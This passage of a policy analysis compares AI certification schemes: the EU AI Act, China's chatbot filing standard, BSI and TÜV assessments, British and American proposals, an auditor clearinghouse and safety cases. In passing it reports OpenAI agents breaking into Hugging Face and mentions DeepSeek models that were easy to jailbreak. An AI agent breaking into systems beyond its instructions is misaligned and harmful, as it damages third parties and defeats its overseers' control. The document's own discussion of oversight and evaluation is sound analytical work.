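The critics mostly object to secret rules rather than secret test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law.

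Hickok argues that the order leaves nobody outside the executive branch able to check the review. It requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Drug approval and vehicle safety rules involve published criteria and records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. A company would find a secret decision much harder to challenge, especially as the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

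Hickok also doubts that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems. The order does not ask the NSA to certify anything, but her point applies to any foreign government that treats the review as an assurance, because that government would have to rely on the judgement of another country's intelligence agency without seeing the evidence.

Secrecy could also make the tests worse. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and two independent research groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks, which other evaluators could use to improve their own tests. Protect Democracy argues that these evaluators cannot know whether the government's review tests for the same failure, or whether companies' new protections conflict with its requirements. Officials could say in general terms whether the review covers this failure without revealing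 the tests, though attackers might learn even from a general answer where the government is weak.

The Federation of American Scientists is most concerned that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes keeping the benchmark classified but having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models. The centres' staff have experience with secret government work, and the centres do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts limit what they can do for others. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

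These centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The centres the federation names already have contracts with the Defense Department, so they might hesitate to challenge the NSA, which is part of it. The federation's other proposal, that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work they do, would be easier to carry out. The criteria would let a hospital or a bank see whether it qualifies without revealing anything about the tests.

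## Laws and proposals that certify something narrower

Several governments and companies already approve AI products, and more schemes are planned. The best-known schemes approve a product for one purpose, a set of test answers, a company's procedures or the people who do the checking. None of them declares a general-purpose model safe, which AISI and CAISI have also declined to do.

### The EU AI Act

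The EU's AI Act regulates systems with a particular purpose very differently from general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as recognising faces in a crowd, screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against legal requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

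In most cases the provider checks its own system. The Act allows this for high-risk uses such as underwriting loans and deciding on social benefits, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that these uses need an external assessment. An outside body must assess a biometric system if the provider has not fully applied the official European standards. Medical devices that already needed an outside assessment still need one.

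According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, an outside assessor of a biometric system reviews the technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. If the system passes, the provider receives a certificate for its technical documentation and an attestation for its quality management. The certificate lasts at most four years, and the assessor can suspend or withdraw it. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

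This scheme has most of the elements of an aircraft certificate, but no numerical limit on risk. The provider must reduce the risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", which leaves a lot to judgement. The scheme certifies only that one system, used for its stated purpose, meets the Act's requirements.

The EU has delayed even this narrow scheme, moving the deadline for systems on the list of sensitive purposes from August 2026 to December 2027. In March, the British Standards Institution (BSI), a private company that writes standards and sells certification, obtained temporary Dutch accreditation to assess biometric systems, according to BSI (2026). By October it was running the service as a pilot because it was not yet a "notified body", an assessor whose certificates count under EU law. DEKRA, a German competitor, had not announced that it was one either.

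Some of the standards are ready. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced a quality management standard and claimed that following it gives a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Authorities would then assume that the company meets the matching requirements unless they had evidence that it did not. The standard covers how a company manages its work, so a company could follow it and still build an inaccurate product.

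General-purpose models receive no certificate. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

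AISI and CAISI lack these powers, which may be necessary for certification but do not guarantee it, since the EU granted them without creating a certificate. A developer can release a model in the EU without the Commission's approval, and the Commission's inaction against a model does not show whether it is safe.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Its signatories must have independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A developer is exempt if its model is already proven comparably safe or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The institute compared the practice of eight companies, using models from 2025:

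- OpenAI named nine outside evaluators for GPT-5, among them AISI and CAISI, but had the final say on which of their findings went into its own report.
- Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators. Its own staff rated how severe the problems were.
- For Meta, which had refused to sign the code, the institute recorded no mention of outside testing.

Tests by a government evaluator can therefore help a company show that it has met the code, even though the evaluator has not vouched for the model.

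### China's filing system

China comes closest to state approval of chatbots. Under rules in force since 2023, a provider whose service could shape public opinion must assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The filing works as an approval because the provider cannot lawfully offer the service to the public without it.

The current standard for the tests is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction says that it supports the filing process. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups:

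- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy
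- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, which count as two risks

The provider needs three banks of test questions: at least 2,000 covering all 31 risks, 500 that the model should refuse, and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. The provider must update each bank at least once a month.

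| What the tester checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |

The sample sizes in the last two rows and the 95% mark come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor. The 90% mark is in the standard itself.

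These pass marks are low enough for a test to check whether a model meets them. A chatbot that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would have about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, while one that does so 92% of the time would have about a 99% chance. The Chinese standard does not require evaluators to show that a model fails less than once in a million questions, which they could never do with a 1,000-question test.

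The resulting assurance is weak. A chatbot can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. It can also answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. If it answers 5% of such questions at random, someone who asks 14 of them has about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

The 31 risks also overlap little with the dangers that AISI and CAISI study. They concern what a service writes, and none specifically mentions hacking, help with biological weapons or an agent that acts outside its instructions. Some of these could fall under the broad entry on endangering national security, but testing for forbidden content is very different from testing whether an agent can take over a network. DeepSeek, whose models CAISI had found easy to jailbreak, helped draft the standard, along with Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and many others. CAISI's test differs so much from the Chinese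 one that a model could easily pass one and fail the other.

The provider does much of the checking. The standard developed from a 2024 technical document, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, under which providers conducted the safety assessment and submitted a report when filing. The current standard also calls for providers to repeat their in-house assessment after important updates. According to the introduction to the English translation, the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

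China's filing system shows that a state can approve AI services at scale once it has decided which failures to count and how many to accept. China made this easier by choosing failures that a tester can see in a single answer.

### BSI's three schemes

BSI announced three assessments on 14 October 2026. One is the biometric pilot, and the other two are voluntary and have no official status under the AI Act.

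The second scheme tests a finished application built on a language model, such as a customer-service chatbot or a tool that summarises documents. BSI can measure how often the answers are correct, whether they agree with the source material and whether they contain abusive language. It tests the application with the customer's data, prompts and filters, so a retailer learns how its own chatbot behaves. A test of the underlying model could not show this. The customer gets an evaluation of the application's strengths and weaknesses, but Biometric Update does not mention a certificate.

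The remaining scheme assesses how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one AI product. BSI compares the company's work with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes gets a certificate, a technical report and the right to display the BSI Mark of Trust. This scheme is the most likely of the three to mislead the public, because a customer who sees the mark on an AI product may think BSI certified the product's safety rather than the company's risk management.

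German certifiers plan something similar. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports that the TÜV organisations, which also inspect cars and lifts, will offer three joint AI certificates from 2027. For one of them, assessors will examine a system's risks in actual use and visit the provider to see how it limits them. The pilots involved a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and an AI tool for care advice. Each certificate will cover a system in a particular setting, so assessors will have a defined use to examine, which a general-purpose model lacks.

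### Britain's plan to certify the assessors

The British department that contains AISI also has a plan for certification, but the plan is about the firms that check AI systems. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Customers have little way of knowing which of them are any good. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the professional body for chartered accountants, sets out the options that DSIT considered:

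| Option | What the approval would show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | A person has the right training or skills | Few courses exist, and the necessary skills keep changing |
| Certify processes | A firm carries out a task, such as testing for bias, to a set standard | High cost, and standards that may soon be out of date |
| Accredit firms | A firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Few technical standards to accredit firms against |

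DSIT favoured certifying professionals first. The law firm Burges Salmon describes process certification and the accreditation of firms as longer-term goals. But DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated industry body with a professional standard, so it planned to begin with a skills framework that could support certification later. It had a cautionary example in cybersecurity, where the time and cost of getting certified had put off many firms.

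AISI said in 2024 that the science was too immature for certification, and a year later its parent department had similar doubts about certifying the testers. The two problems are connected because an examiner cannot fairly judge whether someone tests AI models well until there is some agreement on what a good test is.

One part of the plan is further along. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) is preparing to accredit firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI, but not any particular model.

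### American bills and the White House accord

American proposals mostly rely on private auditors. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify that developers had taken "heightened care" to prevent injury and property damage. The original bill gave developers a strong reason to apply because they could use the certificate as a defence if someone sued over harm from a certified model.

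Under that defence, if a certifier had approved a dangerous model, the victims would have had less chance of compensation, and the developer would have had less to fear from the faults that the certifier missed. Certifiers competing for developers' business would also have been tempted to be lenient. The Attorney General could have revoked a careless certifier's designation, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

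Another Californian bill from 2025, the much more modest AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would not have shown that an auditor was competent or that any AI system was safe.

Members of Congress have considered a national version. According to *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?*, a blog post by the software vendor Airia, a discussion draft from June 2026 would require developers of large models to undergo an audit every six months by a state-licensed auditor. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5 went offline, so some models could be released and taken offline between audits.

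The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. Such an auditor would most likely check whether a company's controls exist and whether staff follow them, so it could give a clean report on a company whose model was dangerous in a way the controls did not address.

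The companies may end up writing the standard themselves. TheZvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. They know more about the technology than any regulator does, but they would also decide what their own auditors look for.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a way to stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that safety claims about AI still rely on tests by the developers or by firms that the developers selected. They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse with four functions:

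1. It would oversee the firms that audit AI systems.
2. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
3. It would collect fees from companies that opt in, and use the money to support the auditing market, including new firms.
4. It would assign an accredited auditor to each audit.

Garcia and Siegel Singh's proposal is based partly on the auditing of company accounts in the United States, where an independent board under government oversight registers and inspects the auditors. Their proposal goes further than that system, in which listed companies still choose their own auditors.

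A doubtful model can be much less likely to win approval if a clearinghouse assigns the auditor than if the developer chooses one. Suppose there are five accredited auditors, each with an independent 30% chance of approving the model. A developer that can sound out all five has an 83% chance of finding at least one who would approve it (1 − 0.7⁵). If the clearinghouse picks the auditor, the chance is 30%, because the developer can't shop around, even though the auditors are no stricter.

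Good evidence for this idea comes from pollution auditing. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, some industrial plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Other plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement did not come from assignment alone.

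Those auditors, however, were measuring known pollutants against a legal limit. The clearinghouse would make auditors more independent, but even an honest auditor needs to know what to measure and what result is acceptable. The clearinghouse's accreditation standards would therefore face the difficulty that made DSIT hesitate in Britain.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. This is a fair concern after the White House's interventions at CAISI. But the clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, so an administration could try to influence the results through accreditation or the choice of auditors.

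The opt-in fee is another weakness, because companies that expect to do well would join while a careless developer could stay out. Procurement rules, customers and insurers could encourage it to join. The Decoder noted that such market pressure could push AI companies towards outside audits even without a government mandate.

### Safety cases and who reviews them

A safety case would address more of the problem than an audit of procedures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk.

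The developer starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one can rest on evidence. For example, a company might claim that offering a model to the public through its own website will not noticeably increase successful attacks on hospitals. It could support this with three narrower claims:

- Criminals without expert skills cannot get useful help from the model, because its safeguards hold up for long enough. The evidence would be jailbreaking tests.
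- The company will detect and close the accounts of those who do get through. The evidence would be exercises in which staff pose as attackers.
- Experts could manage the same attacks with other tools, so the model adds little for them. The evidence would be a study of experts working with and without it.

An outside reviewer would then look for the weakest part of the argument, and might ask how the company knows that nobody will share a jailbreak before it can respond, or whether its staff attack the model as inventively as criminals do. The argument fails if any necessary claim fails, even when the evidence for the others is excellent.

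This method deals with the gap between ability and harm much better than a test score does. The developer must write down a risk model and the conditions of use, and bears the burden of proof. If the developer later releases the model for anyone to download, the argument about closing accounts fails, and everyone can see that the case no longer applies.

British offshore oil rigs work under a scheme of this kind. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Parliament made operators submit a safety case for each installation. An operator cannot run a rig until the regulator has accepted the case.

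But a safety case can be completed without identifying a serious danger. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. A separate company was the independent adviser on the case but did not stop it. People who set out to argue that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and an outside reviewer helps only if they have the time and will to disagree.

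OpenAI began using safety cases in 2026. In a statement on 29 September, it called them "an aspirational north star we are building towards", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledged that it was difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The statement's guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and not the use of a finished model by OpenAI's staff or the public.

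OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that the approach had changed because companies' earlier safety policies mainly covered the release of finished models, but some of the danger now arises during training. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that OpenAI now prepares a safety case before certain training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman also suggested using independent auditors and shared industry standards to increase confidence.

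So far, OpenAI has named only its own reviewers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that an internal advisory group may review OpenAI's safety decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee can disagree with the company's managers, but outsiders cannot tell how often it does. TheZvi thought the plan would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but was unsure whether it would be enough.

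OpenAI later suggested making such arguments an industry standard. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of ability thresholds. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, so others cannot verify them.

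AISI would be an obvious candidate to review safety cases from outside. It could publish its objections to a case without approving anything, which would fit its present role. Accepting or rejecting a case would be certification, and AISI would need legal powers to do that. It would also need an agreed level of acceptable risk, which a well-structured argument does not establish.

### The schemes compared

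| Scheme | What someone approves | Who approves it | Against what | What the approval claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | A system with a stated purpose | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | The AI Act's requirements | The system meets them for that purpose |
| EU, general-purpose models | Nothing | Nobody, though the Commission can test, restrict and fine | The developer's duties under the Act | There is no approval |
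| China's filing system | A public AI service | The internet regulator, partly on the provider's own tests | GB/T 45654-2025 | The service has met the filing requirements |
| BSI, language model applications | Nothing formal; the customer gets a report | BSI | Measures such as correctness | The application performed this well in the tests |
| BSI, risk management | A company's control of one product's risks | BSI | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | The company manages those risks properly |
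| UK roadmap | People first, perhaps processes and firms later | Professional bodies or UKAS | Standards still to come | The assessor is competent |
| California's SB 813 (2025) | A developer's care over a model | Designated private bodies | Their own standards | The developer took heightened care |
| California's AB 1405 (2025) | An auditor's place on a register | A state agency | Enrolment rules | The auditor has enrolled |
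| White House accord | Probably a company's internal controls | An auditor hired by the company | Not settled in public | Probably that the controls work |
| Clearinghouse proposal | Auditors, who then assess AI systems | A federal clearinghouse | Minimum standards for auditors | The auditor is competent and independent |
| Safety case with outside review | An argument about one use of a system | A regulator or other reviewer | An agreed level of acceptable risk | The argument is convincing under stated conditions |

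The schemes closest to working cover a fixed purpose or a visible kind of failure. Schemes for general-purpose models either approve something other than the model, such as the company or its auditor, or are still proposals.

### Certify now or wait?

The best reason to start certifying now is that people already make decisions about AI without a reliable signal. A hospital or a small bank cannot test a model the way AISI does. In a survey for the TÜV organisations, 73% of respondents in Germany said voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies were important. Asked whom they most trusted to test AI reliably, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose manufacturers. In research that BSI cited, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. TÜV and BSI both sell certificates, so they have an interest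 in these answers, but the demand is believable.

Without an official signal, buyers may rely on worse ones, such as the phrase "tested by AISI" or the marks that private certifiers will sell whether or not governments take part.

Supporters can also argue that certifiers shouldn't wait for a perfect standard, because certifying gives them the experience needed to write one. Insurers and merchants had a list of ships classed by seaworthiness in 1764, as Tech Monitor pointed out, long before engineers could calculate the stresses on a hull. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, found that certification schemes in other fields keep maturing after they start. China turned a technical document from February 2024 into a more detailed national standard in just over a year.

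This argument works well where failures are frequent and visible. If BSI approves a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, the retailer will soon find out and BSI can improve its test. Lloyd's of London learned from every ship that sank. But a certifier that approved a model as safe against misuse in biology might see no failures for ten years. It could not tell whether its test was good or nobody had tried to misuse the model, and the first clear evidence against the certificate could be a disaster.

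The main reasons to wait are this danger and how quickly the tests go out of date. Suppose AISI had issued a cyber certificate in 2025 based on a test whose token budget soon proved too small. AISI could have revised the test, but companies that had designed their products around the old one would have had reason to object, and customers would have kept trusting the certificates they already had.

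The standards are still unfinished too. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) is a draft guide to designing certification schemes for AI, and the public could comment on it until 3 November. The EU wrote its requirements for high-risk systems into law before the supporting standards were ready, and then had to postpone them.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies will keep releasing models in the meantime. Franziska Weindauer, who runs TÜV's AI laboratory, wants chatbots to pass a compulsory inspection before release, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). TÜV would probably gain business from such a rule, but she is right that testers involved only during development cannot stop a bad product from reaching the market. However, her point supports a power to block dangerous releases more than it supports certifying everything else as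 safe.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they tend to have different products in mind. The case for certifying now is convincing for a face-recognition system, a care-advice tool or a company's chatbot, because an assessor knows what the product is for and can count its mistakes. The case for waiting is stronger for a general-purpose model that might help with a rare but catastrophic attack, since a wrong certificate could do great harm and ordinary use would not reveal the error.

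Evaluators can make their work more useful before technical standards are agreed. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, observed that companies were already commissioning audits while those standards were being written. It recommended that auditors without agreed standards show their work, including their methods and how they judge their own independence, so that others can evaluate them. AISI could follow much of this advice for cyber tests and reviews of safety cases, but it would have to show far less in biology, where the evidence itself can be dangerous.
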